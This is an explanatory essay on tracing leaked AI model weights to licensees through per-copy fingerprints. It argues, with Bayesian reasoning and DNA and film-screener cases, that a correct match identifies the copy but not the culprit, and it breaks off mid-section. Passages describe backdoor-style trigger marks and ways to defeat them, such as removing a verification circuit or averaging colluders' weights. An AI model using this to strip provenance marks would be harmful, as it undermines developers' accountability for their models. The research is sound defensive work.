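# When a leaked AI model is traced to a licensee: identifying the copy and identifying the culprit

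## What does a fingerprint in leaked model weights identify?

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion of them, and they fit on a memory stick. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, train it further or pass it on. A fingerprint is a hidden mark that a developer puts in each recipient's copy of the weights, with a different mark for each copy. If a copy leaks, the developer can read the mark to learn which recipient it was originally given to.

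Most customers of AI companies never receive a model's weights. They send questions over the internet to a model on the developer's machines, and the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. But a hospital may have to keep patient records inside its own network, and a defence ministry may want a model on computers with no outside connection. A developer may give such customers a copy of the weights under a contract. An organisation that has lawfully received its own copy is a licensee.

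Handing over a model's weights is hard to undo. A copy of the file works as well as the original, costs next to nothing to make and runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't shut it off by closing an account. A website can take a leaked file down, but people who have already downloaded it still have it, as the French developer Mistral found in 2024 when a customer's copy of one of its models appeared online under the name Miqu. The developer can still find out where the file came from.

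The word "fingerprint" has two meanings in the research. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) uses it for recognising a model by its natural traits, without a planted key. Planted marks are now usually called watermarks, although Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) note in *BlackCATT* that "fingerprint" traditionally meant a mark that differs from copy to copy. The traditional sense is the useful one for leaks, because licensees who receive the same model receive the same natural traits, and only a planted mark can distinguish their copies.

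### From a leaked file to a name

A developer traces a leaked model by marking each copy, recording which licensee received which mark, reading the mark in the leaked copy and looking up the licensee who received it.

Suppose that a developer has four licensees, A to D, and that the model sorts pictures into ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The developer picks a hundred images of handwritten digits, which belong in none of the classes, and keeps the choice secret. For each licensee it draws up a different list of answers to those images, and it builds each copy to give the answers on its own list. When a copy leaks, the developer runs the images through it and compares. Five of the hundred might come out like this:

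| Secret image | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list | Leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | ship | frog | truck | frog |
| 2 | bird | bird | horse | deer | horse |
| 3 | truck | cat | ship | ship | ship |
| 4 | frog | deer | airplane | cat | airplane |
| 5 | horse | truck | bird | dog | bird |

The leaked copy matches C's list on every image and D's on one, by chance. With ten classes to choose from, two unrelated lists should match on about one image in ten.

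Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a scheme of this kind and tested it with 100 simulated users. To make each user's list, they ran each image and the user's secret key through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length, random-looking number. The remainder after dividing that number by the number of classes determines the answer for that image. Each copy scored 100% on its own list and far lower on the others. For a ten-class model, the average score on other users' lists was 10% and the highest was 23%, which is roughly the maximum that chance would produce among the 4,950 possible pairs of users. For a model with a thousand classes, the average fell to 0.1% and the highest score to 2%.

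For a leaked file, however, this scheme is more useful as an illustration than as a defence. The secret answers come from a separate verification circuit beside the network, and reading them requires the user's key. Ngo and colleagues prove that the mark survives any change to the network, but the proof assumes the circuit is unchanged, and they claim resistance only against an adversary who can query the model. A thief with the whole file could look for the circuit and remove it.

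Other schemes put the mark into the weights themselves. Much of this work comes from federated learning, in which several parties train one model together without pooling their data. A central server sends each party a copy to train on its own data, merges the changes they return, and sends out new copies. The server keeps handing the model to parties it does not fully trust, which is close to a licensor's position. In *FedTracker*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022) gave each party a random secret matrix $A_i$ and a string $F_i$ of 128 plus and minus signs. The server then adjusted some of the weights $W$ in that party's copy until the signs of the product $A_iW$ matched $F_i$. To trace a leaked file, the server multiplies the file's weights by each party's matrix, compares the resulting signs with that party's string, and picks the party with the closest match.

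That method needs the file, but often the developer can only query a suspicious model through a website. A language model stores a row of numbers for every word in its vocabulary. In *EmbTracker*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose a different word for each recipient and replace that word's row with one that triggers a tell-tale output. In Llama-2-7B, a row has 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the model. The developer then tries each recipient's word in turn. Zhao and colleagues report that verification rates are near 100% and that the fingerprint is highly resistant to further training and to compression of the file.

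The delivery record used in the second step gets less attention, although it is the only source of the licensee's name. If a developer swapped two rows in that record, a perfect fingerprint match would lead to the wrong licensee. Some designs offer partial protection. In *Merkle-Sign* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021), the server signs and publishes a timestamped hash covering the keys in each copy before sending that copy out, which makes it hard to substitute other keys afterwards. Zhao and colleagues have each recipient sign a message with its own private key, and use a hash of the signature to select the trigger word. The trace can also be no more specific than the record. If the record lists organisations, the lookup returns an organisation, and identifying a single machine or user would require a separate mark for each.

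### The holder as traitor

Technical papers usually treat the party identified by a fingerprint as guilty by definition. The phrase "traitor tracing" goes back to a 1994 cryptography paper by Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor about subscribers who pass on their decryption keys. Li and colleagues brought this language to federated learning, writing that if the server finds the secret key it planted for participant $u_k$ in a suspicious model, then $u_k$ "is the traitor". Shao and colleagues wanted their system to "catch the culprit", and Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Leaked the Model?*, called the client whose key is found in the leaked model the "infringer". In later papers, Zhao and colleagues write that a leaked model can be "attributed to a specific culprit", and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues want to trace a leak "back to the malicious participants involved".

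The proofs and experiments behind these phrases are narrower. The two numbered theorems in *Merkle-Sign* show that a participant has only a negligible chance of forging another's key, and that an adversary has only a negligible chance of pirating a published model. Both matter to a licensee who fears being framed by a rival, but neither helps identify who released a copy. The sentence about the traitor follows from the key check alone.

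*FedTracker* reached a 100% "traceability rate" in every experiment, with up to 50 clients. Shao and colleagues read the mark in each client's copy and defined the rate as the share of cases in which the best-matching client was the one holding the copy. They also retrained copies, reduced their numerical precision and wrote new marks over the old ones, and the right client was still the best match. This is good evidence that the reading step works, at least on the small image classifiers they used. None of the simulated clients had a copy stolen, so the tests could not have distinguished a client that was robbed from a dishonest one.

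Zhao and colleagues' formal definition has the same gap. Their tracing function returns the number $k$ when the suspicious model belongs to $\mathrm{Att}(M_k)$, the set of models that someone could produce by altering copy $k$. This condition concerns where a file came from. The sentence introducing the formula uses the word "malicious", but nothing in the formula corresponds to it.

*BlackCATT* deserves a closer look, because Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues treat false accusation as a quantity to bound. They were worried about collusion. Two recipients who average the weights of their copies get a model that works about as well as before, with badly damaged marks. So the scheme scores every participant over many secret test inputs. For each input, let $p$ be the probability with which the scheme hands out the answer that the suspicious model has just given. A participant whose list has that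 answer gains

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

and a participant whose list has a different one loses

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

A match on a rare answer therefore counts for more. At $p = 0.1$ it is worth 3 points, while a mismatch costs a third of a point. For someone whose copy played no part in the leak, a match comes up with probability $p$, so the expected change is

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} - (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = 0.$$

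The scores of unrelated participants fluctuate around zero, while the score of a participant whose copy went into the leaked model rises. Anyone whose score passes a threshold is accused. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set that threshold so that the theoretical chance of a false accusation stayed below one in a million.

The theory assumes that the test inputs are independent of the answers on the lists, and their method of tuning the inputs may violate that assumption. To check, they raised the tolerated error rate to 10% and measured how often the scheme made false accusations. It accused the wrong participant in at most 4.2% of trials after a real leak, and accused someone in 8.4% of trials on models that had never been part of the system. Both rates are within the 10% limit, and they saw no false accusations at the strict setting.

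They count only two kinds of false accusation, accusing the wrong data-owner and accusing the wrong model. If an outsider stole a participant's copy, accusing that participant would count as a success. The threat model omits this case because its only thieves are data-owners who "selfishly steal the model". Shao and colleagues likewise divide clients into malicious ones, who copy and sell, and honest ones. Under these assumptions, the participant whose copy leaked is always the one who leaked it, so calling that participant a traitor causes no error in the mathematics. This simplification is reasonable for studying whether a mark survives retraining. But a developer who adopts the word "traitor" along with the software may apply it to a licensee whose copy was stolen.

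Some researchers have been more careful, though not consistently. Ngo and colleagues describe a user who leaks a model "(un)intentionally", and they conclude only that the breach "stems from" that user. Elsewhere, they name malware and insider attacks as the ways a thief gets the model from its owner, but they do not apply either to the user's copy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *CLMTracing*, plant a different secret output for each user in models that write computer code. They promise in the introduction to identify "malicious users", but when they describe the check itself, they claim only what the evidence supports, which is that a match indicates the model was "distributed to the user associated with that specific output".

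A fingerprint provides a copy attribution, the finding that a leaked file descends from a particular recipient's copy, often with error rates that few other kinds of forensic evidence could match. The terms "traitor", "infringer" and "culprit" imply a culprit attribution, the finding that a particular person or group took or released the file. The papers assume this second finding.

In related work, *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies language models from their natural responses, with no planted mark. The method puts 20 prompts to a model four times each and looks for the closest match among 115 known models. It identified the right model 81% of the time, or 90% with a trained classifier. In a separate test, the method, when tuned to accept 95% of known models, also wrongly accepted 52% of unknown ones, even after an added filter. Hu and colleagues caution that such results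 can be "overinterpreted as evidence of misconduct", and that a false attribution can do reputational and legal harm. They ask for corroborating documents or evidence from the weights, calibrated uncertainty, and "a process for contesting an attribution" before anyone acts on a match in a high-stakes case.

A well-made planted mark seldom points to the wrong copy, but it doesn't show who leaked that copy. A licensee that accepts the match may still have a defense against the charge of leaking, and it needs a forum in which to present it. The discussion below assumes that the match is correct and that the copy leaked after delivery.

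## Why does a correct match not say who leaked the copy?

Suppose that the developer with four licensees has finished its trace, and the file on the internet is C's copy. C is a group of hospitals. At least four different histories could have put the file there:

- C's managers decided to publish or sell the weights, in breach of the licence.
- An employee or contractor who had permission to use the copy took it without C's approval.
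- An intruder with no right to be on C's systems broke in and stole it.
- The copy went astray outside C's own buildings. A courier lost a drive on the way to another site, say, or a subcontractor that ran the model for C let the file out.

C is the wrongdoer if its managers released the file and a victim if an intruder stole it. If an employee leaked it, C is somewhere in between. If the file leaked from a subcontractor, the subcontractor's managers or staff could have released it, or an intruder could have stolen it.

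### The arithmetic of a match

Bayes' rule describes how a piece of evidence should change the odds between two explanations. For explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}.$$

The left side is the odds after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under $H_1$ than under $H_2$. A ratio above 1 supports $H_1$, and a ratio below 1 supports $H_2$. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence is uninformative, as *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues, 2022) points out.

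Now let $E$ be the fingerprint match, $H_1$ an insider's leak and $H_2$ an intruder's theft. Whether an insider or an intruder released C's copy, the file carries C's mark, and the developer reads it correctly with the same high probability, say 0.99. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.99 = 1, so the match doesn't change the odds between insider and intruder. The ratio is also 1 when the suspects are C's managers or the courier. A better fingerprint doesn't help either, because it raises both probabilities equally.

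A match does raise the probability that C's managers leaked the model, but it raises the probability of an insider leak or a breach at C by the same factor. Suppose that before the trace the developer thought each of its four licensees equally likely to be the source. Suppose also that, whichever licensee it was, the developer would have put 5% on a company decision, 45% on an insider and 50% on a breach. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out couriers and subcontractors for simplicity.) Before the trace, the probability that C's managers leaked the model was a quarter of 5%, or 1.25%. The match rules out the other three licensees, which raises that probability to 5%. The probabilities of an insider leak and a breach at C also quadruple, to 45% and 50%, so the match doesn't help the developer tell which of the three happened.

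The ratio is exactly 1 only if the mark was equally likely to survive whoever released the file. Managers who signed a licence that mentions a fingerprint know it is there and have a reason to damage it before publishing, unless they plan to claim the file was stolen. An intruder may not know about it. If marks survived in 60% of deliberate releases and 90% of thefts, the ratio for a readable mark would be 1.5 to 1 in favour of theft over a company decision. These numbers are invented too, but if marks do survive thefts more often, a clean match would count slightly in the managers' favour.

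A more common mistake is to turn an error rate for the match into a probability of guilt. Hicks and colleagues describe a doping case in which a urine sample did not match the athlete but looked like a close relative's. The DNA results were about a billion times more likely if the urine came from the athlete's sister than if it came from an unrelated person. The scientist reported a 99.9999999% probability that it came from the sister. The athlete's lawyer replied that the athlete had no sister, though there was a half-sister. The scientist had confused the probability of getting those results if the urine was the sister's with the probability that the urine was the sister's, given those results. A developer would make a similar mistake by reading the one-in-a-million limit that Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set on false accusations as million-to-one odds that C leaked the model, because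 that limit concerns only which copy leaked.

To separate the explanations, the developer needs evidence that is more probable under one than under another. Suppose C's logs show that one employee's account read the weights file the night before it appeared online. An insider would probably leave an entry like that, though a careful one might copy the file from a backup instead, so give it a probability of 0.6. An intruder might come in with a stolen password and leave the same entry, or come in through a software flaw and leave no employee's name at all. Give that 0.3. Managers who had decided on a release could ask an employee to do it or use an administrator's account, so give that 0.3 as well. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the log entry, and dividing by the total of 0.435, gives the result:

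| Explanation | Before the log | Probability of the entry | Product | After the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company decision | 5% | 0.3 | 0.015 | 3% |
| Insider | 45% | 0.6 | 0.270 | 62% |
| Breach | 50% | 0.3 | 0.150 | 34% |

The developer now has an employee's name, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that a stranger broke in. How strongly the entry points to an insider depends mainly on how often intruders use employees' accounts. If an intruder were as likely as an insider to leave the entry, the probability that an insider leaked the copy would fall to 46%, about what it was before the entry was considered. If an intruder had only a 0.05 chance of leaving it, that probability would rise to 87%. A search of C's systems that found no break-in would change the probabilities again, by an amount that depends on how good the search was.

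The 62% also includes cases in which one employee used another's password, so it is not the probability that the account's owner took the file. If it were, it would meet the more-likely-than-not standard of an ordinary civil claim but fall well short of the proof a criminal court requires.

The starting percentages are guesses. Someone who distrusts C's managers might start at 60% for a company decision instead of 5%, and would reach a quite different conclusion after seeing the log. But the result for the fingerprint doesn't depend on the starting percentages. Two people who disagree about C before the match should disagree just as much once they accept that the copy is C's.

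### From "whose is it?" to "how did it get there?"

Forensic scientists ran into the same problem with DNA. Early tests needed a visible amount of blood, semen or saliva, and the argument in court was usually about whose it was. Once laboratories could get a profile from a few cells, the emphasis began to move to the question "how did this DNA get here?", as *Interpreting small quantities of DNA* (2002) put it. By then Cook, Evett and colleagues had published a scheme for keeping such questions apart, the "hierarchy of propositions" of 1998. Its main levels are source, activity and offence, and they carry over to leaked weights fairly directly:

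| Level | Blood on a broken window | Leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Is the blood Mr A's? | Does the file descend from C's copy? |
| Activity | Did Mr A break the window? | Did C's employee copy the file out, or did an intruder? |
| Offence | Did Mr A commit the burglary? | Did C release the model in breach of its licence? |

A fingerprint match answers the source question, and sometimes that is enough to answer the others too. *The impact of commercialization on the evaluation of DNA evidence* (Jackson, 2013) gives the example of a rape trial in which the DNA in semen, recovered within hours, matches a defendant who says he has never met the complainant. The defence accepts that somebody raped her and that the semen is the rapist's, so a likelihood ratio of a billion for the source of the semen is also a likelihood ratio of a billion for the offence.

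Jackson's other example is a dirty, well-worn scarf that a burglar probably dropped. DNA from its one small bloodstain matches a suspect who lived in squats and often shared clothes. The ratio for the source of the DNA is again a billion. But someone else could have worn the scarf to the house, so the ratio for the burglary is lower, perhaps much lower, and Jackson's scientist doesn't have the information to calculate it. A weights file is more like the scarf than the semen because it can pass from person to person. Unlike with a scarf, someone can also copy the file without removing the original.

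*The Importance of Critically Examining the Level of Propositions* cites a European guideline that allows experts to stop at the source question only where "there is no risk that the court will misinterpret" the answer as being about what somebody did. Jackson thinks experts in England and Wales often stop there anyway, partly because private laboratories generally charge the police more to evaluate activities. He suspects some innocent defendants plead guilty because neither they nor their lawyers realise they can challenge the figure of a billion. Developers face a similar temptation to stop at the source question, because they can read a fingerprint by themselves in an afternoon but need the licensee's logs and cooperation to find out who copied the file.

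Once both sides agree on the source, the strength of the source evidence no longer matters. Hicks and colleagues illustrate this with a stolen car that hits a group of pedestrians. Two men admit to being inside, and each says the other was driving. Proving that both men's DNA is in the car would be pointless, but finding whose DNA is on the driver's airbag and whose is on the passenger's could help. Similarly, if C accepts that the leaked copy is its own, the fingerprint's error rate no longer matters, and the parties need evidence that bears on who leaked it.

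Hicks and colleagues note that biological results give no information about consent or intent, and a leak raises a similar difficulty. An employee who copies the weights to an outside server on a manager's orders may type the same commands as one who does it in secret. Logs might show whether an employee or an intruder copied the weights, but establishing whether the company permitted it takes other evidence, such as messages, payments or testimony.

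The amount of DNA on an object can help show whether a person touched it or someone else carried their DNA to it. In *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, Alviar, Wickenheiser and Hall (2026) modelled a murder case in Idaho in which investigators found a man's DNA on the snap of a knife sheath. In one set of trials, a hand carrying the man's DNA pressed the snap. In the other, that hand shook a second hand, which then pressed the snap. They ran each version twenty times with artificial hands carrying a measured dose of DNA and twenty times with real hands. Direct touch left significantly more of the man's DNA and was more likely to make him the main contributor to the profile. Copies of a digital file are identical unless somebody alters them, so the mark is as clear in the fifth copy as in the first, and its clarity doesn't show how many people passed the file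 on.

### A correct match and an innocent man

In November 2012, a group of men broke into the house of Raveesh Kumra, an investor who lived near San Jose, California. They tied him up and gagged him with tape, and he suffocated. The county crime laboratory found an unknown person's DNA on his fingernails, and the state database matched it to Lukis Anderson, a 26-year-old homeless man with a burglary conviction. The Marshall Project's *Framed for Murder By His Own DNA* (2018) reports that the police charged Anderson with murder, which could have carried the death penalty. A police sergeant told him that he had never seen a DNA hit turn out wrong.

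This match was also correct, because the DNA was Anderson's. But Anderson had collapsed drunk in a shop earlier that evening, and an ambulance had taken him to hospital, which admitted him at 10:45 p.m. and kept him overnight. Kumra's former wife, whom the men had also tied up, put the attack between 11:30 p.m. and 1:30 a.m. The lead detective, Erin Lunsford, eventually recognised the names of two paramedics in the medical records. They had gone to Kumra's house three hours after collecting Anderson and checked Kumra for signs of life. The police, the prosecutors and the defence all agree that the paramedics must have carried the DNA there. Nobody knows exactly how, but the district attorney suggested a clip that measures oxygen through the fingertip, and Anderson's lawyer, Kelley Kulick, thought it could have been the paramedics' uniforms or other equipment.

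The police investigation before the hospital records turned up is perhaps the more useful warning. No phone records placed Anderson near the house, and he had no link to the gang behind the robbery. Lunsford found that Anderson had once been in the same jail as a friend of another suspect, and that this friend had driven through downtown San Jose two days before the murder. He concluded that the gang had recruited Anderson as a local burglar. "They got the DNA, and then they made up a story to fit it," Kulick said. An investigator who looks hard enough could find a connection that thin for many people, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1, but next to a DNA match it looked like corroboration. A developer that already has C's name could read C's staff records in the same way and find a resignation or a late night at the office that seems to fit.

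Another defendant in the case, Javier Garcia, offered a similar defence. His DNA was on gloves that the robbers left in the sink, and his phone had connected to masts near the house that night. His lawyer argued that a cousin, who had since died, had borrowed both the gloves and the phone. The jury convicted Garcia. Both men said that somebody else had carried their DNA to the house, but the other evidence differed, with a hospital record for the first man and phone records for Garcia. Similarly, a licensee that answers a match with "somebody must have stolen it" has described a possibility but not yet given evidence for it.

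The comparison with DNA is unfair to licensees in one respect, because an innocent explanation is much more likely from the outset for a leaked model than it was for Anderson's DNA. Prosecutors called his case a freak accident, and the district attorney said his office had not come across another. It happened only because the same ambulance crew attended both men on the same night, and theft from a company's network needs no such coincidence.

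### The machine, the person and the organisation

For computer break-ins, Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes the machine that an attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. In its main example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. A man called George is controlling her computer from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, and the head of that group is friends with a Russian intelligence officer.

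Finding Karen's computer is the easiest step. Working back from it may lead investigators to the machine in Greece, but technical evidence alone can't establish that George was using it, since someone else may have stolen his password. Lin compares this to knowing whose car killed a pedestrian without knowing who was driving. Lin also argues that deciding whether George was working for himself, the gang or a government depends on law and policy as well as facts.

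For leaked weights, the machine is the server or laptop that the copy left from, the person is whoever copied it, and the responsible party is whoever that person was acting for. A fingerprint leads to the name of an organisation but identifies none of these three. The named organisation, C, may, like Karen, only own something that somebody else used, but it is easy to mistake for the responsible party because responsible parties are usually organisations.

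Lin gives a smaller example that fits the log entry in C's records. A spreadsheet disappears from the computer of an employee, Bill, and network records show that the computer of his supervisor, Susan, deleted it. Susan denies deleting it. The records are accurate whether she has forgotten, she is lying, someone tricked her into deleting it, or someone else logged in under her name.

Investigators can sometimes identify the organisation responsible without first identifying the machine and the person. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant linked a long espionage campaign to a particular unit of the Chinese army with high confidence, although it could not establish the hackers' real names. It relied on the choice of targets, the location of the network traffic and the unit's known mission. A developer might likewise use a contract or a bank transfer to prove that C's managers sold the model,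 without learning which employee uploaded the file.

Sometimes a rule settles a question that the evidence can't. Lin imagines a warship from a country called Elbonia firing a missile at an American one. Elbonia says that the captain acted alone. Lin thinks that Elbonia would have to show this, for example by prosecuting the captain or handing over the ship's orders, because by international convention states answer for their armed forces. A fingerprint identifies the licensee whose copy leaked, much as the ship's flag identifies the navy that fired. Whether a similar rule makes the licensee answer for the leak depends on its contract and on the courts.

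### A formula for guilt

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina, in *Data Leakage Detection* (2011), tried to calculate the probability that a recipient of confidential data is guilty of leaking it. In their model, a distributor gives sets of records to several "agents" and later finds a set $S$ of records somewhere it shouldn't be. Let $R_i$ be the records that agent $i$ received and $|V_t|$ the number of agents who received record $t$. Let $p$ be the probability that whoever holds a leaked record could have got it without any agent's help, for instance by guessing it. The probability that agent $i$ is guilty is

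$$P(G_i\mid S)=1-\prod_{t\in S\cap R_i}\left(1-\frac{1-p}{|V_t|}\right).$$

Each leaked record came from some agent with probability $1-p$, and the formula divides that probability equally among the agents who had the record. Suppose $p=0.2$ and two records leaked, both of which were given to agent 1 and one other agent. The probability that agent 1 did not leak a given record is $1-0.8/2=0.6$, so agent 1's probability of guilt is $1-0.6^2=0.64$. If agent 1 were the only recipient of both records, the probability of not leaking each one would be 0.2 and the probability of guilt would be $1-0.2^2=0.96$.

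A fingerprinted model is the extreme case, with one item and one recipient, so the formula reduces to $1-p$. Nobody can guess seven billion numbers, so $p$ is practically zero and C is almost certainly guilty.

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina count an agent as guilty if at least one leaked record came from it. They treat each agent as a single actor, so their model doesn't distinguish leaks by its managers or staff from theft by an outsider. Adjusting $p$ wouldn't properly account for theft, because they suggest estimating $p$ by asking someone to find, say, a hundred people's email addresses and counting the successes. That measures how public the data is, and it would be near zero for a secret model even on a badly guarded server. Treating each agent as a single actor matters little for their main purpose, which is to help a distributor share out its records so that a leak points to as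 few agents as possible.

To describe C's conduct, the formula needs another number. Let $q$ be the probability that a copy which left C did so without a decision by C's managers. The probability that C chose to release the model is then $(1-p)(1-q)$. With the invented percentages used earlier, $q$ was 0.95 before anyone had looked at the logs. The original formula would have put C's guilt at almost 100%, although the probability that its managers released the model was 5%. A more distinctive fingerprint brings $p$ closer to zero but doesn't change $q$, which the developer can estimate only from evidence about what happened inside C.

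## What happened when leaked film screeners were traced to their recipients?

Film studios have marked copies for individual recipients, and traced leaks back to them, for more than twenty years. Many of these copies are screeners, which studios send to award voters, critics or people in the industry, often before a film's general release. Much like the developer with four licensees, a studio that hides a different watermark in each screener can identify whose copy is on the internet but still has to find out how it got there.

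### The tape and the signature

In September 2003 the seven major American studios agreed to stop sending screeners to award voters, because they thought the copies contributed to piracy. Film-makers protested, and in October the studios made an exception for members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars. A federal judge overturned the ban that December.

*Screening the Screeners*, a 2005 law journal article by Grossman, describes the conditions attached to the exception. The studios would send only VHS tapes, because a low-resolution tape is less useful to a pirate than a DVD. Many tapes had a watermark that identified the intended recipient. Each Academy member had to sign a contract accepting full responsibility for the tapes, and would be expelled immediately for letting one be pirated.

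According to the Los Angeles Times' *Screener Ends Up on the Internet*, members who signed the form promised to know where every screener was "at all times", keep the tapes inside their home or office, let nobody copy them, and not sell them or give them away. A violation would be grounds for expulsion and might bring civil and criminal penalties. About 80% of the 5,803 eligible voters signed.

The promise about whereabouts creates a custody duty, an obligation to keep the copy safe. A member can break this duty without leaking anything on purpose, for example by leaving a tape in a taxi. The duty makes a watermark much more useful, because the Academy can act without finding out who copied a tape. If a file on the internet came from a member's tape, the member probably lost track of the tape or let somebody copy it, and the form forbids both.

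Three leaks that investigators traced by watermark turned out very differently:

| Films | Watermark pointed to | Who copied the tape or disc | How that came out | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Last Samurai*, *Mystic River* and others (2004) | Carmine Caridi, an actor | Russell Sprague, a friend of Caridi | Caridi's admission and a search of Sprague's house | The Academy expelled Caridi, and a court ordered him to pay $309,600. Sprague pleaded guilty and died before sentencing. |
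| *The Hateful Eight* (2015) | Andrew Kosove, a film executive | Not publicly known | It didn't | Apparently nobody |
| *Creed* and *In the Heart of the Sea* (2015) | A client of the talent agency Innovative Artists | The agency, according to Warner Bros. | The studio contacted the agency, which handed over a log | The agency settled a lawsuit |

### Carmine Caridi

In January 2004 the Academy learned that a copy of *Something's Gotta Give* was online. The Los Angeles Times reported that visible and hidden marks identified the tape as the one sent to Carmine Caridi, a 69-year-old actor who had appeared in *The Godfather: Part II*. The Academy's executive director, Bruce Davis, telephoned a member he declined to name and asked how the tape had ended up on the internet. The member promised to call back with a fuller explanation but never did, and had not answered a follow-up letter. At that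 stage, the match and the member's silence were consistent with guilt, carelessness or fear.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2004), the watermarks on seven leaked films led to Caridi, who admitted sending his tapes to Russell Sprague of Homewood, Illinois. The FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) adds that Caridi had been sending Sprague nearly every screener he received, about 60 films a year, for at least three years. Agents who searched Sprague's house found copying equipment and hundreds of screeners, many of them already converted to DVD. Backstage's *FBI Arrests Man in Oscar Screener Case*, citing the FBI's affidavit, reports that Sprague had supplied Caridi with the shipping boxes.

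The watermark could not have identified Sprague, because every copy he made had Caridi's mark on it. Investigators got his name from Caridi, and the search then gave them evidence that didn't depend on Caridi's word. The copies may have passed through other people before they appeared online, since the FBI attributed the online release to a pirating group and the Justice Department said Sprague had distributed DVDs to various people.

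A burglar who took one tape would account for one leaked film, but seven leaked films suggest either an arrangement like the one with Sprague or a thief with access to all the tapes. Similarly, a developer that sends a licensee several marked models over a year and finds all of them online can probably rule out a single lost drive, but not an intruder who stayed inside the licensee's network all year.

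The Sun Journal's *An Illinois man was arrested with hundreds of copies of Oscar "screeners"* reports that Caridi said he had only lent the tapes to Sprague as a friend and did not know about the copying. The Academy did not need to decide whether this was true, because giving a tape to a friend broke the form's terms whatever the friend did with it. On 3 February 2004, less than two weeks after Sprague's arrest, its board voted unanimously to expel Caridi. Day's *Academy ousts actor involved in 'screener' flap* gives the reason as Caridi's admission to the FBI that he had passed the tapes on. So even under a contract this strict, the board had his admission as well as the watermark when it voted.

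Warner Bros. sued both men over *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River*. Caridi never responded, so the court entered a default judgment against him. According to Law Journal Newsletters, the court ordered him to pay $150,000 for each film, the maximum for wilful infringement, plus $9,600 in legal fees, and issued a permanent injunction.

In *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. Caridi*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California also recorded that Sprague had mailed some of the copies, and at least one of the original tapes, back to Caridi's home. If so, it is hard to believe Caridi knew nothing about the copying. But this was a default judgment, in which a court generally accepts the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so nobody had tested this claim.

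The size of the award depended on Caridi's intent. Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004) quotes the judge as calling the conduct "particularly egregious" and says he emphasized that it was deliberate. The $300,000 award is therefore a poor guide to what a court would have ordered if someone had stolen the tapes.

Prosecutors listed Caridi as a co-conspirator in Sprague's indictment but had not charged him at that point. Sprague pleaded guilty to one count of copyright infringement, which carried up to three years in prison. He died in his cell at 52, possibly of a heart attack, before a sentencing hearing set for March 2005, according to a news story reposted online under the title *Movie pirate dies rotting away in jail*. Years later, Caridi said in The A.V. Club's *The only person ever ousted from the Academy opens up*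 that he made copies of screeners for his family and that "everybody does it".

### *The Hateful Eight*

A piracy group called Hive-CM8 put Quentin Tarantino's *The Hateful Eight* online a few days before its release on Christmas Day 2015. Screen Daily covered the leak on Monday 21 December and by the next day had reported that the copy was sent to Andrew Kosove, co-chief executive of the production company Alcon Entertainment.

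The Hollywood Reporter's *Hateful Eight: Leaked Screener of Tarantino's Western Linked to Hollywood Exec* reports that the FBI, working with the film's distributor, matched a watermark on the leaked copy to a DVD that the distributor had sent to Kosove. An office assistant had signed for it. On the Tuesday, agents went to Alcon's offices to ask staff who had held the disc and when. The press published Kosove's name the same day.

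Kosove said that the disc "never touched my hands" and that he had not known it was delivered. The Independent printed his statement under the headline *The Hateful Eight leak traced to Point Break producer*, which was accurate about the disc but easy to read as an accusation. Business Insider's *The leak of Quentin Tarantino's latest movie has been traced back* was more careful and reported that there was no evidence Kosove was involved in the leak.

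Anyone can deny having seen a disc, so the denial alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the delivery record. The record names the man the disc was meant for and the assistant who took it at the door, but someone else could have copied it. After it was signed for, the disc might have sat in a post room or on a desk, within reach of colleagues, visitors and cleaners. A DVD keeps no record of who has played or copied it.

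Chew (2015) reports in *Pirates Apologize For Leaking Quentin Tarantino's New Film* that the pirates, Hive-CM8, said they got their copy "from a guy on the street" and apologised for the trouble. The group would have had good reason to say this whether the disc came from an executive, an assistant or a thief, so the claim hardly helps to identify the source. Even if the story were true, the man might have got the disc from somebody else.

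The group also said that it had about 40 films and would release them one after another, which could have been a more useful clue. If the watermarks on the other films had also led to Kosove, investigators could have concentrated on people who handled his post. If each had led to a different person, a thief somewhere on the delivery route would have been more likely.

Kosove told The Hollywood Reporter that Alcon would help the FBI and run its own investigation, according to LAist. No charges against Kosove or anyone else over this leak seem to have become public. His name has been linked to it for more than ten years because of a match and a delivery address.

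### Innovative Artists

In late 2015 Warner Bros. sent screeners of *Creed* and *In the Heart of the Sea* to Innovative Artists, a Los Angeles talent agency, to pass on to one of its clients. Both films were on a pirate site by December, while they were still in cinemas. Deluxe, which Warner Bros. paid to look for leaks, read the watermarks and traced the copies to the client, as TheWrap's *Warner Bros Sues Innovative Artists* reports.

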